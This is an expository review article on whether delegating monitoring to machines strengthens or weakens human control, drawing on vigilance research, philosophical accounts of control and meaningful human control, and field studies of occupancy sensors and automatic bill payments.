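# Does delegating monitoring to automated systems improve or weaken human control?

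## What monitoring is, and why people do it badly

Monitoring means watching a process, a person or a machine for a state that calls for action. Lifeguards, nurses watching a heart trace and parents listening for a cough at night all do it. An automated monitor is a device or program that does some of this watching and then warns, blocks or acts. Smoke alarms, cockpit warnings and automatic brakes are examples, as are the AI programs that now check what other AI programs are about to do.

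People have long disagreed about whether delegating monitoring to machines increases or reduces human control. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum on airliner cockpits, doubted that moving a function from a person to a machine always makes the whole system safer, and already called the question age-old. One side points out that machines do not tire or forget. The other replies that people stop looking when a machine watches for them, and then cannot step in when it fails.

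### The steps of monitoring

When a pan of oil starts to smoke on a kitchen stove, a person or device has to detect the smoke (sensing). The smoke has to stand out from ordinary cooking steam (noticing). Someone or something then has to decide whether it means a fire or only a hot pan (judging). Finally, somebody turns off the heat or gets everyone out of the house (acting).

A cook does the sensing, noticing, judging and acting. A smoke alarm takes over the sensing and noticing. It also does a crude part of the judging, because its maker has set how much smoke triggers it, but it cannot distinguish burnt toast from a burning curtain. It leaves the acting to whoever hears it. A stove with a heat sensor and a cut-off switch takes over the acting too.

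Automated systems can also act with different degrees of independence. *Automation* (1997), a National Research Council chapter on air traffic control, includes a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without human input. The middle levels matter most here. A stove could beep and wait for the cook to press "off", beep and cut the power after thirty seconds unless the cook objects, or cut the power first and report afterwards. The cook has less control over the outcome with each option, even though the sensor is the same.

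### Three arrangements

A smoke alarm's role depends on what the people in the house are doing. While someone is cooking, the alarm is a backstop, an automated monitor that checks work a person is still doing. At night, when everyone is asleep, the alarm replaces human monitoring. If a robot does the cooking while its owner sits nearby, ready to intervene if it goes wrong, the owner is supervising automation. This is the reverse of a backstop because a machine does the work and a person watches it.

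Wiener and Curry made much the same distinction. When designers automate control, the operator monitors the computer, and when they automate monitoring, the computer monitors the operator. A cockpit can have a lot of one kind of automation and little of the other. People can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. For example, a pilot's failure to notice that the autopilot has disconnected is an argument against making people monitor machines, but not against having a machine monitor the pilot.

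Real systems often combine human supervision with an automated backstop, and both can fail at once. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami in clear weather when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The captain and first officer removed the bulb housing and had trouble putting it back, while the autopilot held the aircraft at 2,000 feet. Then the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft sank in a slow spiral until it hit the ground. The crew were supposed to be supervising the autopilot but never noticed the loss of height, even though the cockpit voice recorder picked up the sound of the altitude chime meant to warn them.

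One arrangement can also become another without anyone deciding that it should. A cook who starts leaving the kitchen because there is an alarm on the ceiling has turned the alarm from a backstop into a substitute, even though the alarm itself hasn't changed. Researchers call two habits of this kind automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is checking an automated function less than it needs, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias is using an automated cue instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself.

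### Detection rate, miss and false alarm

Comparing a person, a machine, and the two working together requires common measures of how well each monitors. The detection rate is the share of real hazards that a monitor catches. A miss is a real hazard that passes without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning when there is no hazard. If a block of flats has ten kitchen fires and the alarms sound for nine of them, the detection rate is 90 percent, with one miss. If burnt toast also sets off the alarms on forty evenings, that adds forty false alarms but doesn't change the detection rate. An alarm that rang constantly would have a detection rate of 100 percent, so the detection rate is little use on its own.

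To address this problem, psychologists borrowed signal detection theory, which separates a watcher's sensitivity from their criterion. A count of detected signals alone mixes the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the watcher can tell a signal from the background. The criterion is how much evidence the watcher requires before reporting a signal. In the standard version of the theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals the watcher reports, F is the share of non-signals the watcher wrongly reports, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A watcher who reports 84 percent of signals and 16 percent of non-signals has a d′ of about 2, as does one who reports 50 percent of signals and about 2 percent of non-signals. The second watcher can tell signals from the background as well as the first, but misses about three times as many because of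 a stricter criterion.

### Mackworth's clock

Research on why people monitor badly began with a military problem in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as the watch went on, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

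Mackworth built a similarly dull task and published the results in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface one step every second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. That is roughly one skip for every 100 to 150 movements.

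Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. The break fully restored performance. Mackworth also tried two additions to the two-hour watch. In one, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply once it came. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone, where participants were told to expect more signals, but this had no effect on their performance.

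This fall in the detection of rare signals over time on watch is called the vigilance decrement, and later laboratories have found it repeatedly. The National Academies chapter reports one estimate that the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection starts near 85 percent and ends near 75 percent. In the other two, it starts around 70 percent and ends a little above 50 percent. The starting points deserve as much attention as the declines, because people in those two tasks were missing about three signals in ten even when fresh.

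### What causes the decline

When detection rates fall, watchers may be losing some of their ability to tell signal from background (their sensitivity), or they may need stronger evidence before they report a signal (a stricter criterion). They may also stop attending for stretches at a time, during which they make neither catches nor false alarms. Researchers have disagreed about the explanation since 1963, when one pair concluded that the criterion had become stricter and another pair, using a different clock task, concluded that sensitivity had dropped. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in most of them.

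Klein and Feltmate describe a problem with those measurements. People in vigilance tasks raise very few false alarms, so when they become stricter about what they report, their false alarm rate can barely fall and only their detection rate drops noticeably. The formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tried to get around this problem. They had 356 people judge whether the gap between two small marks exceeded a set width. To provoke any loss of sensitivity, they forced a pace of 40 judgments a minute and added flickering visual noise. They also varied the width of the gap, which let them estimate each possible cause separately. Watchers became stricter and lapsed more often, but there was decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate, writing before that experiment,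 thought it unwarranted to rule out lost sensitivity in every situation, and that still seems right for tasks unlike this one. But strictness and lapses now look like the main causes of the vigilance decrement.

One explanation for why watchers become stricter is that they start out expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A 1978 reanalysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. If this is right, the decrement is partly a sensible adjustment to long stretches without signals. That is a problem for safety monitoring, which consists almost entirely of such stretches, but a smoke alarm with a fixed threshold avoids it because it doesn't adjust.

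The lapses have rival explanations, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, lay out. Hard watching may use up a limited mental resource. Alternatively, dull watching bores people until their thoughts drift, or they keep weighing the task, without being aware of it, against more rewarding things they could be thinking about. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory covers the facts, though they point to new experiments in which greater motivation and interest slowed the decline. A simple story of exhaustion has trouble with that. It has trouble with feedback as well. In an 18-minute task, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found that measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40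 with it. (Whether that measure really captured sensitivity is open to the doubt above.)

### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

People's performance at monitoring declines over time less reliably than the textbooks suggest. The best field evidence comes from English breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts' cancer detection did not fall over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which for most of them meant over two hours of reading. Their reading time dropped from about 74 seconds a case to 55. The share of women they sent for further tests also fell, from 4.66 percent at the start to 3.24 percent by the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

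Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four studies of the vigilance decrement in real work, out of about 600 on the subject. Wartime radar operators showed it. A later group of 16 air traffic radar operators did not, and neither did airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Over their first hundred cases, Norwegian mammogram readers came to find about 5 percent fewer cancers and raise 19 percent fewer false alarms, which looks more like they were getting stricter about what to flag than getting tired. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where someone else imposes the watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that it also appears in studies of automated driving and military surveillance.

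The mammogram readers were specialists who set their own pace, took breaks when they liked and had to make a decision on every case. Someone watching an autopilot or a wall of monitors in a control room has none of these conditions and is more like Mackworth's participants. The vigilance decrement is therefore a reasonable concern when people supervise automation, but it is weak evidence that every expert reader gets worse after half an hour.

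The case for delegating does not depend on the decrement, because people miss things from the first minute. Among the English women, screening found 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years. If all of the later cancers count as misses, two experts per case caught about 81 percent. That is a harsh measure, since some of those cancers will have grown after the visit. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite an undercover test in which airport screeners missed over 70 percent of mock weapons and explosives.

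People also monitor badly because they are often busy with something else. Wiener and Curry thought this was the main reason to automate monitoring in the cockpit. They argued that pilots tend to deal with one thing at a time, and will follow a difficult turn so closely that they lose track of airspeed, while the number of things to watch keeps growing. The Boeing 747 of their day had 455 warnings and alerts. They rated a human crew member well above any device, though, at noticing that a colleague had fallen ill or was behaving strangely.

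Much everyday monitoring also depends on remembering to look, such as checking the oven at six or the bank balance before the rent goes out. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the intended time. *Prospective memories in the wild* (Rummel, Snijder and Kvavilashvili, 2022) combined diaries with prompts during the day to track whether people did what they had meant to do. Factors already known from laboratory research accounted for a substantial part of the difference between fulfilled and unfulfilled intentions, so these lapses are far from random. An alarm removes the need to remember the oven at six, but someone still has to set it.

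A machine may catch what a tired or absent person would miss, but the person may then watch less, which could shrink the gain or turn it into a loss. An arrangement could also catch more hazards than before while leaving its owners without overall control, that is, the power to decide whether and how a machine does a delegated task, and to change or end the delegation. Whether delegating monitoring is wise therefore depends on whether the whole arrangement catches more of what its owners care about and whether they keep overall control.

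## The argument that delegating monitoring increases control

In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, the philosophers Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argued that handing a task to a machine doesn't always reduce control, though it is natural to assume that it trades some control for convenience. The essay, written for a book about robots in film, opens with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that works perfectly with the crew until it tries to kill them. Their main example, the lighting in a university corridor, is much more ordinary but more useful.

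### Control and controlling

The argument starts with physical skills. A beginner at tennis looks at the racket, thinks about the swing and still misses. A good player does neither, because after enough practice these details are handled without conscious attention. People who have typed the same PIN for years no longer think about the digits. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio count this as delegation too. In their view, people can delegate in this way because they have become better at the task, so someone with more control over the whole activity does less to control its parts.

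The claim that delegating monitoring increases control sounds paradoxical only if control and controlling are the same thing. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio hold that control is a capacity, whereas controlling is an activity that takes time and effort, and that a person can have either without the other. They imagine a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night while thieves get in unnoticed from underneath. She is controlling without having control. Likewise, someone who can't play tennis can't control the shot, however hard they stare at the ball. An adult walking along a pavement, by contrast, has control over their steps without monitoring them.

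The corridor lights example applies the same argument to machines instead of bodies. With a sensor, nobody has to switch the lights on or remember to switch them off. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the department has still not lost control of its lights, because it has only outsourced the monitoring. The department may even have more control over its energy use than before, since the lights now go off even when the last person out is lazy or forgetful.

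Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish a strong claim, that outsourcing the activity of controlling may result in more control, from a weak one, that it need not result in less. Suppose a department's staff leave the lights on 30 nights out of 100. If a sensor takes over and leaves them on only 5 nights, the department has gained control over its energy use, as the strong claim allows. If the sensor also leaves them on 30 nights, the department has saved some effort without losing control, which supports only the weak claim. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio don't choose between the two, because either is enough to answer someone who opposes a technology only on the ground that it takes control away.

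Both claims are only about what can happen. One well-designed corridor would establish either of them, and neither implies that delegation usually works this well. For a particular device, the strong claim amounts to a prediction that the device will do the job better than the people it relieves. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio presume that this is normally true, since otherwise it would be unclear why anyone had delegated the job. But they admit in a footnote that there can be other reasons, such as commercial pressure. A university may have installed sensors because a supplier persuaded it to, for example.

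### Overall control and the off switch

The argument holds only if the people who outsource an activity keep overall control of the system that now carries it out. For the corridor lights, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think it is crucial that the users take part in the decision and that it can be reversed. The department has control if it voted for automatic lighting at one meeting and could vote it out at another. It doesn't have control if university administrators imposed the lighting and the department has no say, even if everyone likes the lights and they save a great deal of energy.

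A tenant whose landlord installs a good smoke alarm is safer, but by this standard the tenant has gained control only if they had some part in the decision and could reopen it. The same goes for employees whose firm installs software to check their work. So it makes little sense to ask whether a monitor increases control without saying whose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that one group may be in control in a situation where another has lost it.

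Someone might object that a vote at a meeting is too weak, and that the department controls the lights only if there is a button somewhere that returns them to manual operation. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reply with a story about a visitor who complains, reasonably, that a different system would use even less energy. The department could hardly answer that the matter was out of its hands because there was no button. It would have to offer to raise the issue at the next meeting. (They add that this intuition depends partly on the lights serving everyone's purposes in the first place.)

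They think an off switch is sometimes necessary, though, such as for a military drone that operates autonomously. A political leader who took part in the decision to deploy such drones may be responsible for what they do, but no longer controls them if nobody can shut them down. People can be responsible for events beyond their control when they had some control over earlier steps that could foreseeably lead to those events.

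Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio give no exact rule for when a switch is needed, and say one would be hard to establish. The obvious difference between their two cases is how much time people have to correct a mistake. A month of badly timed lighting costs a little money and can be corrected at the next meeting, but a drone can kill somebody before a meeting can be held. A sensible reading of their condition is that people must be able to reverse the delegation before serious harm is done. A stove with an automatic cut-off would therefore need a control within the cook's reach, while a phone call during office hours might be enough for a monthly payment.

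### When direct control is better

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend delegating everything. They prefer direct, conscious control when there is reason to think that an automatic routine conflicts with a person's wider goals, or that outsiders could take it over and use it against that person's interests. Their discussion of how badly automatic behavior can go wrong starts with Kenneth Parks, who killed someone while sleepwalking. They later returned to the case in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility* (Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci, 2017).

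A routine can conflict with a goal, as when a driver who means to stop at the pharmacy follows the usual route home instead. Automated monitors have the same weakness. A spam filter may do what its maker built it to do and still hide the one message its owner was waiting for. Senders can also learn what sort of message gets through and write accordingly. In both cases the filter may be working as designed, so an owner who checks only that it is running will not find the problem.

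Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio defend the comparison with tennis and walking against the objection that machines go wrong in ways that bodies do not. They answer that bodies malfunction too, perhaps less predictably, since nobody designed them. They add that people don't always know what is influencing their own behaviour, and cite experiments in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, without noticing any influence. They acknowledge that other researchers have had trouble replicating such results, and make the point conditional on the findings being sound.

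This answer shows that there is no sharp line between delegating to one's own habits and delegating to a device, but the two can still affect a person's abilities differently. A tennis player who stops thinking about the swing still practises it hundreds of times a match, whereas a pilot who engages the autopilot stops practising flying by hand. The player can delegate because of their own competence, but the pilot relies on the autopilot's competence, which is no longer available if the autopilot stops.

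### The control paradox

Di Nucci (2020) later named the general puzzle in *The Control Paradox*, observing that people often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that it is taking control away from them. One possible explanation, based on the distinction between control and controlling, is that people notice they are doing less and mistake this for a loss of control.

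The book also applies the idea to politics. According to The Living Library, Di Nucci starts from the view that voters delegate power to representatives to govern themselves better, and that recent populist revolts show that many of them feel powerless as a result. Di Nucci suggests that a better understanding of delegation could help. But the comparison is awkward for the 2014 condition, because an election is a very clear example of a reversible decision in which people take part. If voters can remove a government and still feel that they have no control, either the feeling is a poor guide or control requires more than a periodic chance to reverse the delegation, and possibly both. A government can do a good deal between elections that the next vote won't undo.

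### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio later developed stricter conditions with another philosopher, Jeroen van den Hoven. Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons had widely agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose whole job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to influence the process.

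Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. For example, someone with agoraphobia may know that they ought to go outside to rescue a person in the street and still be unable to, because the process behind their actions doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

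The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. A system can produce good results for a while without meeting this condition. One image classifier seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies, but had actually learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Automatic lights can have a similar fault. Staff want light while someone is in the room, but a motion sensor detects only movement, so the lights may turn off while someone is reading quietly.

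The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training or experience. Although nobody intends misuse, the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

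Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system as it acts, so to that extent the account supports the 2014 argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with Roorda, who had argued that commanders could keep control of a weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures, without an operator approving each attack. But they do not accept that existing procedures are enough. Before a launch, a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether staff could deactivate it immediately. Commanders may not be able to make these judgments even if a rule requires them to.

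The account also does not specify whose reasons a system should track. They might be the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its user. Lights that administrators impose on a department could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the department has no control over them in the 2014 sense. Meaningful human control also does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions.

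In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. They distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on a single action, from distal reasons, such as a person's plans, values and professional duties. In their example, an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence declines several meetings over a week, each for a sound reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares a great deal about supervising students and would reject this pattern, but could have approved every refusal without noticing it.

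Baum and colleagues want the person to do more before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the person sets the agent's purposes, its limits, the values it should respect and when it must come back and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects the pattern of what it did and revises those terms. This resembles the department that votes on its lighting and reconsiders later, though with much more to decide. Baum and colleagues argue for this partly because people have difficulty sustaining attention, and partly because an agent is of little use if someone must review its every step.

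An operator described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) had AI agents write the code and do much of the technical review, but she decided what went into the live product and what the agents could carry forward as lasting instructions. She also denied them access to the product's data. She needed to know what each automated reviewer had examined and what its report could show, but she didn't need to reconstruct every decision about the code.

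### Does the capacity survive?

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio are right that having control differs from actively controlling, so people who stop watching have not necessarily given up control. But this distinction also leaves their conclusion open to objection, because if control is a capacity, whatever weakens that capacity reduces control. People who delegate monitoring may pay less attention to the task, and over time they may lose the skill to do it themselves. They would then have less control by the argument's own standard, even if they could still vote to end the arrangement.

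Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Suppose a corridor sensor sticks and the lights stay on every night for a month. The department can still reverse its decision by voting to remove the sensor, but that power is no use until somebody notices the fault. Its members may not notice, because they are at home at night and another office pays the electricity bill.

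In the 1972 crash near Miami, a much worse example, the crew could have taken over from the autopilot at any moment but didn't know they needed to. Being able to reverse a decision, or even switch the system off, is therefore not enough to give people the kind of control needed to prevent a crash.

A defender could reply that the crew kept the ability to monitor the plane but didn't use it. A pilot who is looking at a light bulb can still look at the altimeter, just as someone who is asleep can still speak French. This general ability may be enough when a fault develops slowly, because somebody will eventually look. But safety depends on a narrower ability to notice the particular failure in the circumstances and time available. If a fault does its damage within two minutes, a person who would have taken ten minutes to recover has no control over the outcome.

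Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio quote a relevant passage from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, though for another purpose. Ryle contrasted ordinary walking, which needs no thought, with that of a mountaineer crossing ice-covered rocks in the dark, who thinks about what he is doing and is ready for emergencies. Walkers can safely ignore the pavement partly because they feel ice when they reach it and can start paying attention again. Someone who has delegated monitoring to a machine needs a similar cue, and they won't have one if a failed monitor looks the same as a monitor with nothing to report.

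The corridor is therefore close to the best case for the argument. A failed sensor does little harm, is usually obvious, and can be handled by flipping a switch. Flying an aircraft and checking a complicated program differ in all three respects. The strong claim could still hold in those cases, because a machine may prevent more errors than its users' loss of attention and skill causes. Whether it does is an empirical question that depends on how much the machine catches, how much less its users catch once they have it, and whether they can take over when it fails.

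Returning monitoring to people doesn't necessarily restore the control they have lost. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if an AI system asks people to verify its steps too often, they may start approving by habit. It also warns against placing people in a chain of delegation merely to absorb the blame when something goes wrong. Baum and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the scheme they propose. Written terms and inspection records can give the appearance of control even when no one exercises it, and a scheme that asks too much of a person without support will fail in practice.

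Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already accepted the need for such evidence when they called for research into when drivers using assisted cruise control are, in practice, able and motivated to do their part. Researchers have since begun to test this. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, compares measurements of how drivers interact with partial automation with the drivers' own reports of how much control they had. Both are needed because drivers can feel in control of a car when they are not.

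## Everyday devices: light sensors, automatic payments, reminders and spelling checkers

The argument from the corridor lights holds only if a sensor makes up for people's forgetfulness without making it much worse. Pigg, Eilers and Reed (1996), in *Behavioral Aspects of Lighting and Occupancy Sensors in Private Offices*, tested nearly the same case in a new business school building at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. For 11 months they recorded, minute by minute, whether each of 63 private offices was occupied and whether its overhead lights were on.

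### Light sensors

Every office had a sensor that could detect people by sound or movement. In 18 of them, it switched off the lights roughly ten minutes after the last person left. In another 21, the researchers disconnected the sensor from the lights but kept it recording, so the lights stayed on until somebody used the switch. (The other offices had lights that also adjusted to daylight, which makes them less useful here.)

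People with working light sensors were about half as likely as people without them to switch off the lights when they left. They did so for about 50 percent of long absences. In all but one of the offices without a working sensor, people switched off the lights for at least 90 percent of absences of four hours or more. The sensor offices varied widely around their average, though. In seven of the 18, people still switched off the lights for more than 90 percent of long absences, while in four they hardly ever did and left the job to the sensor.

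One woman in the comparison group hadn't realised that her sensor was disconnected, and asked a member of the project team why her lights didn't go off on their own. Once she knew, she began switching them off by hand. She had been relying on monitoring that wasn't happening, but she could discover this because lights left on in an empty room are easy to see.

Pigg and colleagues used the disconnected sensors to estimate how much this kind of reliance reduced the savings. People in the comparison offices had no reason to change their habits, so the researchers added up the time when the lights there were on but a connected sensor would already have switched them off. By this estimate, the sensors would have saved 234 hours per office per year if nobody had changed their habits. To find the actual saving, the researchers compared how long the lights were on in empty rooms in the two groups,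 adjusting for differences in when people were at work. The actual saving was 164 hours, or about 14 percent of the lighting that the comparison offices used.

The missing 70 hours, about 30 percent of the possible gain, were lost because people left the lights to the sensor. Those who used to switch them off at the door now let them burn through the ten-minute delay. The loss was largest late in the afternoon, which suggests that most of it came from people going home. The sensors still saved energy overall, but an estimate based only on the light wasted before they were installed would have overstated the savings by about 43 percent.

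Two wall switches let people choose one, two or all three bulbs in each fixture. People with working sensors used full brightness 95 percent of the time that their lights were on, compared with 89 percent for the others. Pigg and colleagues suggest that people who rarely touch the switches also rarely choose a dimmer setting. The evidence for this is weaker, and four unusual offices account for much of the difference. The extra power would cancel about two-thirds of the 164 hours saved if those offices are included, and about 18 percent if they are not. The sensors still saved energy in both cases, but people made less use of the dimmer settings, which nobody had meant to automate. Two-thirds of those who answered a survey said they preferred having both switches.

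Each sensor cost $50 or more and saved about a dollar of electricity a year, so as a way of saving lighting energy it was a poor investment. People's reliance on the sensors was not the main reason. Even the full 234 hours would have been worth less than $1.50. The sensors had little to save because the professors were often away and already careful. In the offices without working sensors, somebody left the lights on overnight only three times in 11 months. (The sensors also controlled heating and ventilation, where they may have saved more, but the researchers didn't study that.)

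Sensors did better in a federal office building in San Francisco. In *Comparison of Control Options in Private Offices*, Jennings, Rubinstein and colleagues (2000) found that they saved 20 to 26 percent of lighting energy over seven months. The Milwaukee study suggests that this estimate may be too high. Jennings and colleagues recorded how long the wall switches were on in offices with sensors, and assumed that the lights would have been on for just as long without them. If people leave the switch on because they have a sensor, part of the estimated saving is energy they would otherwise have saved by switching off the lights themselves.

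On a comparison floor without sensors, people had their lights on for 8.4 hours a day. On the two floors with sensors, the switches were on for 8.4 and 8.9 hours, so there was no clear sign that the sensors had changed anyone's habits. The lights on those two floors were actually on for only 6.7 and 6.8 hours, which also gives a saving of about 20 percent compared with the floor without sensors. Jennings and colleagues still said that they could neither confirm nor refute the Milwaukee finding about long absences, because they hadn't recorded when people were in their offices on the comparison floor, and cleaners switched off the lights on every floor at night. People on the comparison floor did seem to leave their lights on during short absences, which would increase the saving from a sensor.

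How much of the task a sensor takes over also matters. *Impact of lighting control schemes on occupant satisfaction and energy* (Gilani and O'Brien, 2018) studied 25 offices at Carleton University in Ottawa where the lights came on automatically when someone entered and went off 15 minutes after the last movement. The lights were typically on 1.6 times as long as the rooms were occupied, and many occupants didn't want them on because there was plenty of daylight. The researchers changed the settings so that people had to switch on the lights themselves, with automatic switch-off after 30 minutes. Energy use fell by an average of 62 percent, and most occupants preferred the change. There was no comparison group, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. People forget to switch lights off but seldom forget to switch them on when they can't see, so there was little need to automate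 switching them on.

None of these studies measured a shared corridor like the one in the philosophers' example. Pigg and colleagues suggest that sensors may save more energy in places such as bathrooms and conference rooms than in private offices, because nobody feels responsible for the lights there. This is plausible because there is more waste to prevent, and people who never switched off the corridor lights can't become less careful about them. The philosophers' example may therefore be better than the private office results suggest, but somebody would need to repeat the Milwaukee experiment in a corridor to find out.

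### Automatic payments

A household that pays its electricity bill by hand also finds out how much it has spent. An automatic payment takes over only the task of paying on time, but the household may stop checking the amount too.

Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, found that enrolling in automatic payment raised household electricity use by 4.0 percent and commercial use by as much as 8.1 percent. The billing records covered 1994 to 2010 and came from a publicly owned utility in South Carolina (ECD Online, *Consumers use more energy if they don't see the bill*). Customers no longer had to look at their bills, and Duke Today (2015) describes the result as "reduced salience", meaning they were less aware of what electricity cost. For a household paying $120 a month, a 4 percent increase comes to about $58 a year, which could easily exceed what automatic payment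 saves in late fees.

Sexton measured electricity use rather than attention, so reduced awareness is an inference, but a related finding supports it. Low-income customers in a program that evened out their bills over the year used 6.7 percent more electricity. When the bill is the same in January and May, even a customer who reads it learns little about how much they used in either month. Sexton suggested letting payments go through only after the customer has opened an email, clicked through to a website or read a text message. Customers would then see the price every month again, but they could also forget to pay.

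Much more money is at stake with credit cards. British cardholders can set up an automatic payment for the full balance, a fixed sum or the minimum due, which is normally the month's interest and fees plus 1 percent of the balance. Paying the minimum keeps the account in good standing, but clearing a debt that way typically takes many years.

Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, followed a large random sample of British cards over two years. After people switched to automatic minimum payments, the share of monthly payments they missed fell from about 12 percent to about 1 percent. The remaining missed payments were probably mostly due to a lack of money in the bank account. But the share of months in which people paid more than the minimum, though less than the full balance, also fell, from about 40 percent to 10 percent, even though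 they could still pay extra by hand.

People who set up an automatic minimum payment may already intend to pay less, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore matched cards that switched with similar cards that didn't, and compared their repayments over the six months before and after the switch. Switching reduced repayments by about 40 percent, or £148 on average. They read the percentage directly from a coefficient of about −0.4 on a logarithmic scale, but an exact conversion gives a fall of about a third. Another method, based on how many other people in the same postcode district were switching, also showed a large fall.

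A simulation then estimated what the same cardholders would have paid, including extra late fees, if they had never switched to automatic minimum payments. Cards that used these payments at any point could have saved about 19.8 percent of their interest and fees, equal to about 8.4 percent of all interest and fees in the credit card market. By this measure, automatic minimum payments left people worse off, but the simulation doesn't count the value a cardholder might place on the clean credit record that comes from never missing a payment.

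Wang studied a credit card serviced by an American financial technology company and found a similar benefit. Automatic payment raised the chance of making at least the minimum payment by 20 to 29 percentage points, more than doubling it. Among customers who didn't default, it also reduced full payments and the average amount paid. But these customers' purchases and balances fell too, so the American results differ from the British findings of growing debt.

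If the automatic minimum keeps repayments low, steering people away from it should reduce their debt. Sakaguchi and colleagues tested two ways of changing the choice in an online experiment in which 699 people imagined receiving a £977 bill. Leaving out the minimum payment raised the average repayment from £447 to £535. Asking people first whether they wanted to pay in full raised the average from £438 to £545.

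Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, tested a related change with real cardholders and got a more discouraging result. Their redesign of the automatic payment options cut the share of people enrolled to pay the minimum from 36.9 percent to 9.6 percent, but debt had not fallen after seven payment cycles. Many people chose an automatic payment only slightly above the minimum, and others did not enroll in automatic payment at all, so missed payments increased.

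This makes it harder to blame the automatic minimum alone. Sakaguchi and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that inattention was the cause. Some cardholders may have little money to spare, and others may choose a low automatic amount to be safe and never get round to paying more. In either case, raising the automatic payment by a few pounds won't do much. The evidence is strong that automatic payments prevent missed payments, and fairly strong that people who switch to the minimum then pay off less. The evidence on whether a better default would fix the problem is much weaker.

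### Reminders and saved lists

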